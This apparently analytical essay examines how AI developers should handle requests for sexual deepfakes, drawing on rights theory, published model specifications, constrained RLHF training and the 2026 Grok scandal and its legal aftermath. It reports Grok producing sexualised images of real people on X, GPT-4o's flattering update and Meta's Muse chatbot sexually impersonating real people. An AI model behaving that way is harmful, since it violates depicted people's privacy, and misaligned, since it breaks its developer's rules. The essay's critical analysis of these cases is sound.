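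Respondents had to assume that they never learned the video existed, so their objections can't rest on distress at finding out. They could still have worried about the video leaking, so this is imperfect evidence that people object to the act itself. Other respondents did reason from harm, including one who accepted a partner's sexual deepfake "as long as it doesn't get shared".

A comparison with real images supports the view that consent matters more to people than sexual content does. Of 154 respondents, 116 found it totally acceptable for partners to create real intimate images with consent. None of them found it totally acceptable for a partner to make a sexual deepfake without consent.

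Consent is permission for something, so a developer still has to say what the depicted person controls. One candidate is her likeness, but that right would be very broad, and a model that enforced it strictly would refuse to put a friend's face on a birthday card. About a third of Brigham and colleagues' respondents rejected even an AI video that a partner made for entertainment, showing them playing a sport, but most did not.

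The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) for a narrower, distinct right to control who has access to one's body and intimate life. She argues that a fake nude violates a woman's sexual privacy even though the body shown isn't hers, because it gives her a sexual identity she didn't choose and displays it to others. The wrong also doesn't seem to depend on deceiving viewers. According to Brigham and colleagues' summary of research by Kugler and Pace, labelling a deepfake as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual videos but not in sexual ones.

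Request (b) is a harder test of this right. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Carl Öhman described "the pervert's dilemma": most people think it is permissible to have private sexual fantasies about a real person, and a deepfake that nobody else sees can look like a fantasy in another medium. One of Brigham's respondents made a similar point, saying they couldn't stop people from fantasising about them, or from writing down or drawing the fantasy.

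One reply is that an image, unlike a thought, can leak, but that makes (b) a risk of harm rather than a wrong in itself. Öhman thought the answer was to consider sexual deepfakes as a social practice that degrades women, since a single private image might seem harmless. A defender of sexual privacy could instead say that making a realistic record of someone's body in a sexual act takes away a decision that is hers, whether or not anyone else sees the result. This last argument is the strongest reason to refuse (b), but also the easiest to reject for someone who thinks all wrongs are harms.

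### The four requests

| Request | Would helping violate someone's rights? | What preferences can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sexual deepfake for public posting | Yes | How to decline |
| (b) Sexual deepfake for private viewing | Yes, if the right covers making an image as well as sharing it | How to decline |
| (c) Finding existing ones of a celebrity | Probably | How to decline, and what other help to offer |
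| (d) Love story about fictional men | No | Whether and how to write it |

For (c), the argument for refusing is that each viewing uses the celebrity's image again without her consent, and the model would be helping. Somebody who reads a stolen diary wrongs its owner even if another person stole it. The opposing argument is that the violation happened when someone made and posted the image, and that a search engine bears little responsibility for it. But a model that finds such images for a user identifies what the user wants and supplies it, so its part in the viewing is hard to dismiss.

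Refusing every search would also hurt the people the right protects. A woman looking for deepfakes of herself, or a lawyer acting for her, may need to find the images to have them removed. A model can't easily tell either of them from a voyeur, but it could still explain how to report the images and which services help take them down, without showing them to anyone.

Ratings alone can't separate (c) from (d), and an estimate of the celebrity's suffering separated them only when the estimate was large enough. A rights-based rule separates them because only (c) involves a real person, who hasn't agreed to it.

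But allowing the model to write (d) doesn't guarantee that it will. The decision still depends on the raters' preferences, whose strengths add up to −215. To guarantee the story, the developer needs to recognise a second right, held by the reader, that stops other people's disapproval from counting as a reason to refuse. Mill and Dworkin both provide arguments for such a right. It is weaker against a company than against a government, because a reader refused by one chatbot can try another, and the maker of a homework tutor has good reasons not to offer romance at all.

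### When the model can't tell

A model can rarely verify whether a picture shows a real person, or whether that person consented. Suppose users request 1,000 nude images of people they say are invented, but ten are based on photographs of real people. A filter that blocks 90% of the images of real people and 5% of those of invented people would stop nine violations, miss one, and refuse about 50 innocent requests. A stricter filter might catch all ten but refuse 400 innocent requests.

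Critics say that rights were supposed to rule out this kind of weighing, yet the developer still has to decide how many innocent requests to refuse in order to prevent one violation. They are partly right. Nozick discusses at length how to treat acts that only risk violating a right, and finds no simple answer. But the developer is weighing mistakes in detection, and never has to ask whether a known violation would please enough people to justify it.

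Developers can remove some of the uncertainty by asking the person concerned. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, people could record themselves to confirm their identity and then choose who could use their likeness. Developers can also act against users afterwards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break its rules or get round its safeguards may lose access.

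### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and both include limits that no user can lift. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has almost exactly the two-step structure of a rights-based rule. It begins with "root" rules, which no one outside OpenAI can override. Subject to these, it "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to OpenAI's own adjustable instructions, the businesses that build on the model, and users. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

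The rule on sexual content is one level lower, where OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age. By default, the model should not produce erotica or "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities", except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. If a user asks for a steamy story about a couple on a train, the recommended reply is a version without explicit detail. Under these rules, the model would write the romantic story in (d), but not an explicit version.

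This rule sorts requests mainly by how explicit the content is, and only partly by whether it wrongs anyone. An explicit story about invented lovers and a sexual deepfake of a real woman both count as erotica. The words "non-consensual sexual activities" don't separate them, because a deepfake can show an apparently willing person who never agreed to the picture. OpenAI distinguishes them in a comment beside the rule, saying it is exploring ways to allow erotica for adults "while drawing a hard line against potentially harmful uses like sexual deepfakes". The company had held this position since the first edition in 2024. Joanne Jang, who worked on that edition, said then that users should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow, but that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated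 porn*.

Under another root rule, which bears on (c), the model must not hand over private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". A search can therefore be wrong even when the material is already public. Whether a fake image counts as private information is less clear, since it contains no true fact about the person.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec with one built around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which would include a depicted person. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, and businesses and users direct the model within them. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and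 found the company's most basic commitments unchanged and the order of authority much the same. The new edition puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law as reasons for root rules. That moves it closer to protecting individuals, although the 2025 wording on sexual content may no longer be in force.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. It has a short list of hard constraints that Claude should never break, whatever the instructions or arguments. As in Nozick's account, these limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent the actions of others. The list prohibits producing material that sexualises children, but it doesn't cover sexual deepfakes of adults. For most other requests, Claude is meant to weigh considerations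 including whether the people who would bear a harm have consented to it and how valuable the creative work is. Claude should easily reach the right answer on (a) by weighing these considerations, although no fixed rule requires that answer.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' documents, reports that significant gaps remain. It also mentions an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model strikingly flattering, which OpenAI's own rules prohibited. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI as still saying of the Model Spec's 2026 edition that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

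### Training with a limit on harm

Written rules have to influence training somehow. One early method, which Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023 as *Safe RLHF*, replaced the single score of ordinary training with two. Raters judged separately which of two replies was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A positive cost meant that a reply was unsafe and a negative one meant that it was safe. Training then aimed to:

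maximise average reward, subject to: average cost + *d* ≤ 0

Here *d* is a number the developer chooses, and a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. To apply the limit, training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + *d*)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises harmful replies. Training raises λ whenever the average harm score is over the limit and lowers it when the score is under the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

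This limit is weaker than a right because it applies to an average. Suppose a model gives 99 very safe replies, each with a cost of −1, and makes one sexual deepfake with a cost of +50. The average cost is −0.49, so the model meets the limit when *d* is zero. The safe replies to 99 users offset the violation of one person, which is the kind of trade Dworkin and Nozick wanted rights to prevent.

Later researchers tightened the limit. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed Rectified Policy Optimization, which penalises unsafe behaviour on each prompt, so that safe replies to other prompts can't make up for it. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) added a statistical test, so that a trained model passes only if it meets the limit at a confidence level the developer set in advance.

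Neither change settles where the limit should be. The cost model is trained on raters' judgments, so their disagreement about severity becomes disagreement about cost. With majority labels, for example, a reply that helps with (c) counts as safe and the limit never applies. To enforce a right, the developer would have to ask raters to apply a rule instead of voting on it, using a narrower question such as whether the reply shows or finds sexual images of a real person without evidence of consent.

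### How far trained principles carry over

No list of forbidden requests can cover everything users will ask. A model that has learned to refuse "make a nude picture of my neighbour" should also refuse to swap the neighbour's face into a pornographic film, even if its training never included such a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues for teaching models values as well as instructions, partly because they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

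*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) provides some evidence that teaching reasons helps. Training an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave well, also reduced misconduct. Training on examples that closely resembled the test raised the model's score on it but brought no improvement in separate audits.

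This favours explaining why consent matters over drilling a model on thousands of refusals. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments tested how an AI behaves when it faces a dilemma of its own, whereas the concern with sexual deepfakes is what it will do to a third person at a user's request. A model could also learn too broad a rule from refusals, such as that anything sexual is forbidden, and then refuse (d) too. Training on pairs of requests that differ only in whether a real person is involved would help prevent this. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document teach little about difficult cases because several considerations already settle the answer.

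### Who writes the list

A rights-based rule gives great power to whoever decides what counts as a right, which at present is mostly the developers. A company that protected people from sexual deepfakes could use the same mechanism to forbid criticism of itself, and raters could not stop it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried asking the public for input.

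In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. Both models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

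The organisers still needed a voting rule to choose the principles. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and favoured statements that both groups supported, in effect multiplying the two levels of support. A statement with 90% support in each group scores 0.81, while one with 95% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. This protects each group from having the other's principles imposed on it, but it also tends to leave out whatever people disagree about most. For example, it left out a statement that put individual liberty above collective welfare, which is close to the question of whether rights should be trumps.

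The same calculation shows what such an exercise could do for the four requests. If 94% of women and 94% of men supported a ban on (a), it would score 0.88 and easily make the list. In the invented pool, a ban on (c) has the support of 60% of women and 30% of men, so it scores 0.18. A principle that the model should help scores 0.28. Neither would make the list, and the developer would have to decide (c) some other way. (Polis would form its groups from people's votes, not their sex, which could make the result more extreme.)

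OpenAI's exercise, published in August 2025, started from its existing rules. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to prompts on which people's values differ, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec recommended. The rankings and the Spec mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided what to change. It revised some of the Spec's wording and declined or postponed other changes, including one that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

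A sample of 1,000 people will include few victims of sexual deepfakes. If the sample votes on rights, the majority could leave a minority unprotected, which is the problem rights were meant to solve. National constitutions usually deal with this by keeping the list of rights general, so that its drafters can't know which side of a future dispute they will be on, and by making the list hard to change. A developer can do both and also publish its reasons. A rule such as "no realistic sexual images of real people without their consent" is easier for outsiders to inspect and challenge than a reward model's scores.

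### Agreed norms in place of pooled preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different source for the list. They argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. Standards could differ between systems, so a medical chatbot and a tool for novelists wouldn't need the same rule about nudity.

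They also think current training confuses two kinds of judgement. A rater who picks the more harmless of two replies is judging them by one norm, but training treats the choice as if it showed what the rater wants overall. A supporter of (c) might enjoy the pictures and still agree, if asked, that a public assistant shouldn't help people find sexual images made without consent, but pooled preferences record only the enjoyment.

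The proposal draws on contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if each person affected has reason to accept it. For (c), a ban would deprive a user of some entertainment, but without it a celebrity would lose control over how strangers see her body. The ban would also protect the user from sexual deepfakes of himself. For (d), a religious objector may dislike the love story, but a rule that let disapproval block stories would let other people block devotional stories too. Both sides therefore have a reason to accept a norm against interfering with each other's reading, even if they still disagree about homosexuality.

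In actual negotiations, someone has to decide who has a stake, and people with more money or better organisation usually get better terms. The people whom future users will depict don't yet know that they will be depicted, so they can't send a representative. If the developer avoids these problems by imagining what reasonable people would agree to, the agreement is only as good as the developer's imagination. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not a finished method. The main advantage of their approach for sexual deepfakes is that people may agree on a rule without agreeing on how bad an act is, which is what most surveys on the subject have measured.

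### Satire, art and public figures

Public figures have to tolerate many unwelcome portrayals. In 2016, American artists displayed statues of a naked Donald Trump in several cities, and a strict right over one's likeness would have prohibited them. Critics fear that a model built to protect such rights would refuse to produce political cartoons, nude paintings and scenes about real scandals.

A narrow right avoids most of this because it covers only realistic sexual images of a real person. It leaves out caricatures, written satire and pictures that embarrass politicians in other ways. Very few political points require a realistic sexual video of an opponent. A satirist could label the video as fake, but Kugler and Pace's research suggests that a label does little to reduce the harm people see in it.

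Fame also doesn't end a person's right to privacy. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. By the same reasoning, a celebrity's public performances are open to comment and parody, but her body and sex life remain private.

The case for a right against sexual role-play by a chatbot posing as a real person is weaker than for sexual images. Cole (2026) reported in *No One Is Like This* that Meta's AI agent Muse exchanged sexual messages while impersonating real people. One user wanted to see whether it would stop a fan scenario that was pushing boundaries, and found that it encouraged her. Fans have long written sexual fiction about celebrities, and nobody could mistake it for a recording. A chatbot that replies as the celebrity is more lifelike than a story, but it doesn't show the celebrity's body. Surveys of sexual deepfakes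 offer little guidance on such role-play because they covered pictures and videos.

### Whether rights are as disputed as severity

Some critics argue that individual rights are a Western idea, and that a list of them would impose one culture's values just as a pool of American raters would. The evidence suggests that this is truer of (d) than of (a), because people seem to agree more about what the depicted person can demand than about what a reader can. Most people in all ten countries that Umbach and colleagues studied thought the depicted person was entitled to be upset, whereas The Future of Free Speech found opinion divided on statements supporting homosexual relationships.

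Governments have also agreed on some rights without agreeing on the reasons for them. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Article 12 protects everyone from arbitrary interference with their privacy and from attacks on their "honour and reputation". The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around the declaration, reported that the participants agreed on the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Gabriel suggests that human rights could offer a similar basis for agreement about AI.

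People's reasons for objecting matter again in difficult cases. Someone who thinks a sexual deepfake is wrong because the woman didn't consent won't object if she does, but someone who thinks it dishonours her family may still object, and may also object to a picture she made of herself. A developer who writes "without consent" into the rule has adopted the first view. People who hold either view agree on (a) and (b), which is a good reason to put those acts on the list first. They disagree about consensual adult material and (d), where a developer that serves many countries has to choose between the two views, even if it calls its choice a right.

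## One behaviour for everyone or different behaviour by country, and the Grok case

A developer could avoid that choice by letting the model behave differently for different users, groups or countries instead of combining their ratings. This works well when a request affects only the person making it, but badly for sexual deepfakes, because the person depicted is affected by a setting that someone else chose.

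### Personal, group and country settings

The most individual version gives every user a reward model of their own. Learning one from scratch would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make, so researchers assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common ones. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues learned a small set of basic scores from many people's comparisons. For a new user, they estimate only how much weight that person gives to each:

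user's score for a reply = (*w*₁ × first basic score) + (*w*₂ × second basic score) + …

About ten responses from the new user are enough for a useful estimate. In a test with real people, the personalised replies beat GPT-4o's ordinary replies 67% of the time.

Request (d), the love story about two fictional men, shows how the weights work. Suppose the first basic score is 1 for any love story, and the second is 1 if both lovers are men. A supporter with weights of 1 and 0 gives the story +1. An objector with weights of 1 and −7 gives it −6, but would give +1 to a love story about a man and a woman. Averaging everyone's weights gives a score of −2.15, so nobody gets the story. With personal weights, the model writes it for the supporters and writes a different one for the objectors.

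An easier option is to steer one model towards the values of a whole group. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues tried the simplest method, telling OpenAI's models to answer survey questions as a person from a particular country would. For GPT-4 and two later versions, this brought the answers closer to those of real respondents in 71% to 81% of countries. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2023 that a similar instruction changed a model's answers but could make them stereotyped. Newer models may imitate a country better, but people within a country still disagree. Grouping users by gender would probably change even less, since Ali and colleagues' models behaved almost alike whether they learned from women's or men's ratings.

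Developers can also vary a model's behaviour by the user's location, often because the law requires it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". A model adjusted to meet such rules follows the government's preferences, which may differ from the public's.

### Who bears the result

Two hypothetical countries have 1,000 adults each. In the stricter one, 600 people object to request (c), finding existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity, and 400 would like the model's help. In the more permissive one, 300 object and 700 would like help. The celebrity lives in the stricter country. Opinion on (d) divides the same way.

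| What decides the model's behaviour | People who get help with (c) | People who get the story in (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One majority vote across both countries | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Each user's own preferences | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| The majority in the user's country | 700 | 700 |
| The stricter country's majority, for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| The depicted person's consent first, then each user's preferences | 0 | 1,100 |

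Personal settings handle (d) well. Readers in the stricter country get the story even though most of their neighbours disapprove, while a country setting would take it away from 400 of those readers. Some objectors will still dislike other people reading it, but that is an external preference, meaning a preference about what other people do.

The same settings do not protect the celebrity in (c), because the only settings that apply are those of the person requesting the images, who clearly wants them. The 900 objectors' settings only make the model refuse their own requests, and they were never going to request these images.

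Country settings protect her from her neighbours but not from people abroad. The model could instead apply the rules of her own country, but it would have to know who she is and where she lives. She would also lose protection if she lived in the permissive country, although the harm to her would be the same. Applying the stricter country's rule everywhere would protect her, but it would let that country's majority decide what everyone else may read.

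Only the last row of the table treats (c) and (d) differently, because it limits what users can personalise. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which governments and companies set limits and individuals adjust the model within them. The earlier questions about rights remain, since somebody still has to set the limits for everyone.

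### What users asked Grok to do

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk owns along with the social network X. X users can publicly send Grok requests, and it replies in the same thread. In late December 2025 it became able to edit pictures, and users soon found that it would undress people in photographs. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a flood of such images, mostly of women and girls, some showing women in violent or humiliating scenes.

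Making and posting a sexual deepfake used to mean finding a tool, uploading a photograph, producing the image in private and then sharing it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* points out that Grok combined these steps into a single public act. Every request to Grok on X for such an image was therefore a version of (a), a sexual deepfake for public posting, which people condemn more than anything else in the surveys.

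The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of children. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), said that the misuse of AI for intimate images was well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remained limited.

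*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (November 2026) provides some of that data. X declined the researchers' request for official access, so they repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexual images of a real person made at a user's request. One researcher checked all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

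Users most often asked for more revealing clothing (60.4% of the confirmed cases), a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or the removal of clothes (42.2%), and many asked for several changes at once. The researchers classed four in five of the people depicted as feminine-presenting. In most conversations, users targeted a single person.

| Who was depicted | Share |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
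| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |
| Others | 16.7% |

These categories are rough, because the AI model's labels matched those of human checkers only 52% of the time. Its labels for the number of people in a picture and their gender presentation were much more accurate. The public figures it named included American entertainers, Indian actors, a South Korean singer, a Turkish media figure and Musk himself. A country setting based on the user's location would have protected these people unevenly.

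The confirmed cases came from 839 accounts. Nine of them produced a fifth of the images, and suspending those nine would have removed about 310 cases from the sample. But 669 accounts appeared only once and together produced more than 40% of the images, so suspending repeat offenders could not have solved the problem.

The 3% figure is a share of the pictures Grok made, so it doesn't measure how often Grok refused. It also leaves out private use and deleted conversations. Each case put a sexual image of a real person in front of the public, so 3% is more serious than it may seem.

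When three of the researchers judged the same 200 conversations, their agreement on whether the user had asked for such an image was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters usually agree much less when asked how harmful or toxic something is. This supports asking raters whether a rule applies instead of how bad an image is, although ordinary raters would probably agree less than these three, who were colleagues working from the same instructions.

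### How X and xAI responded

X at first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January 2026, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Harrison Dupré reports that Musk first reacted by laughing at the images, and that he praised X's user growth while the images spread.

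On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. X said that paying users who broke the law would be easier to identify and hold accountable. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it turned the feature into a premium service. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* summarises an audit by Lefkowitz, which concluded that X had made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

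On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. These applied everywhere and to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images were illegal.

Musk defended this approach by saying that Grok made images only when users asked for them and that its operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state. He said Grok was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones, in line with American R-rated films. He said this would vary by country. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship.

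Parts of this defence are reasonable. Users chose to make the requests, and several countries punish them for it. Standards for nude pictures of imaginary adults can sensibly vary between countries, much as film ratings do, because the pictures show no real person who could be harmed. But that reasoning doesn't apply to pictures of real people, who may live under different laws from the user. Blaming users also leaves out the company's part, since Grok made and published the images.

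The restrictions also did not cover every version of Grok, according to a Politico report relayed in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*. All the data in the November study were collected after both January announcements, so the 3% describes what still happened with the new measures in place. Without earlier data for comparison, the study can't show whether the measures reduced the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images on Grok's platform in June.

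### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X the same month. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune. In October, when Ofcom warned X about hate and terrorist material, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still described the Grok matter as an inquiry.

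The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* mentions a separate investigation under European data protection law. In early December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided.

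That article sets out what the Commission could hold against X. The company has published three annual risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle examines how the companies and products are connected and concludes that Grok is either part of X or so closely related that the reports should have covered it.

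On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that sexual deepfakes made by Grok and shared on X broke the country's privacy law, and that the company's changes didn't go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The commissioner reached this finding without relying on a law written for deepfakes.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, on 23 November 2026. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that executives deliberately allowed sexual deepfakes to attract users to a lagging product. Virginia alleges in its complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The states have yet to prove this in court. X responded with a long public statement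 that, by Harrison Dupré's account, was much more serious in tone than Musk had been in January.

### What the law covers

Most of these cases rely on laws about platforms, privacy or misleading consumers. Laws written for sexual deepfakes differ in whether they target the person who makes the image, the person who shares it, the person who looks at it, or the company that supplies the tool.

| Place | Making | Sharing | Viewing or keeping | Supplying the tool |
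|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crime since February 2026 | Crime since January 2024 | No specific offence | Government has promised an offence |
| United States (federal law) | Left to the states | Crime since May 2025 | No specific offence | No specific offence |
| South Korea | Crime since 2020 if meant for distribution, and in all cases since October 2024 | Crime since 2020 | Crime since October 2024 | Not the target of the 2024 law |
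| European Union | No common offence | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | No common offence | Banned since December 2026 |
| Germany | No separate offence | General laws on portraits and reputation | No specific offence | EU ban applies |

Britain's Parliament passed a law in 2025 making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake, but the government brought the offence into force only after the Grok images appeared. The offence also covers asking someone else to make one and doesn't require any intention to share it, so it applies to request (b), a deepfake for private viewing. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

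The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. X needed this requirement. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites a 2024 audit in which X quickly removed images reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. The paper also cites a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that new American regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. That study predates the 48-hour requirement, which helps only after an image is public.

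Nearly all American states have laws of their own, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) found that several of those that criminalise creation don't clearly define who the creator is. In the Grok case, the user typed the request, xAI's model made the picture and X displayed it, so a court could reasonably call more than one of them its creator.

South Korea goes furthest in punishing individuals. Since 2024, making a sexual deepfake has been punishable by up to seven years in prison, and knowingly possessing or watching one by up to three. A user who made request (c) there would risk prosecution, while the other places mostly do not punish viewers.

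Germany has offered less protection than one might expect from looking at its neighbours. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, sexual deepfakes were not yet a crime in themselves there, and the justice ministry was still drafting a bill. Victims could use broader laws, but those deal mainly with spreading an image, so they largely don't cover (b).

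The EU's new ban instead targets the tools. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) prohibits anyone from selling or launching an AI system intended to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

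The ban covers only real, identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to anything like (d). It doesn't apply to (c) either, because (c) involves finding an image rather than generating one. The ban on using such tools may also not apply to many private users, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

A larger gap is partly clothed images. The ban excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it appears not to cover editing a photo to put a stranger in a bikini. In the Grok study, requests for revealing clothes and sexualised outfits were more common than requests to remove clothing. Because these categories overlap, it is impossible to say what share of the images the ban would have covered, but it would probably have missed many. X's January restriction on bikini edits was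 broader on this point than the European law.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, but enforcement had begun only a day earlier, too soon to judge the ban. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best way forward when the Commission has yet to enforce its existing rules against X. But the Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess wide-ranging risks, while the ban also applies to a small company that sells only an undressing app. The Commission is using both, and has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading through their services.

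### Which rule each arrangement resembles

Laws often don't follow public opinion, so X's blocks by country aren't necessarily majority rule applied one country at a time. In all ten countries that Umbach and colleagues surveyed, including the United States, the average respondent leaned towards making creation a crime, but American federal law doesn't make it one. South Korea punishes viewing, the act that respondents judged most leniently. Legislatures also weigh things that a survey leaves out, such as whether police could enforce a law without searching everyone's phones.

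Limiting Grok's image tools to subscribers partly resembles an intensity-weighted rule, because only people who want the feature enough to pay for it can use it. X did not give this as its reason. The comparison is weak because subscribing also depends on how much money a user has, and the price does not reflect how the people depicted feel.

The British and South Korean bans on creating such images are closer to a rights-based rule, since no number of satisfied viewers can make up for the missing consent. The American duty to remove images also protects the depicted person, but she has to find the image and ask for its removal. This favours celebrities with lawyers over private individuals, who made up nearly a quarter of the people depicted in the Grok study.

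European law is also based on consent, but it requires companies to have adequate safeguards rather than perfect ones. The Council of the European Union says measures can be adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images. Regulators must therefore decide how many failures to tolerate, as a developer does when setting a filter.

Criminal law can also match the punishment to the seriousness of the act, while a model asked for a sexual deepfake has to make it or refuse. South Korea allows a longer sentence for making a sexual deepfake than for watching one, and its judges can consider the circumstances of each case. People who agree that both acts are wrong can therefore argue about the length of the sentence.
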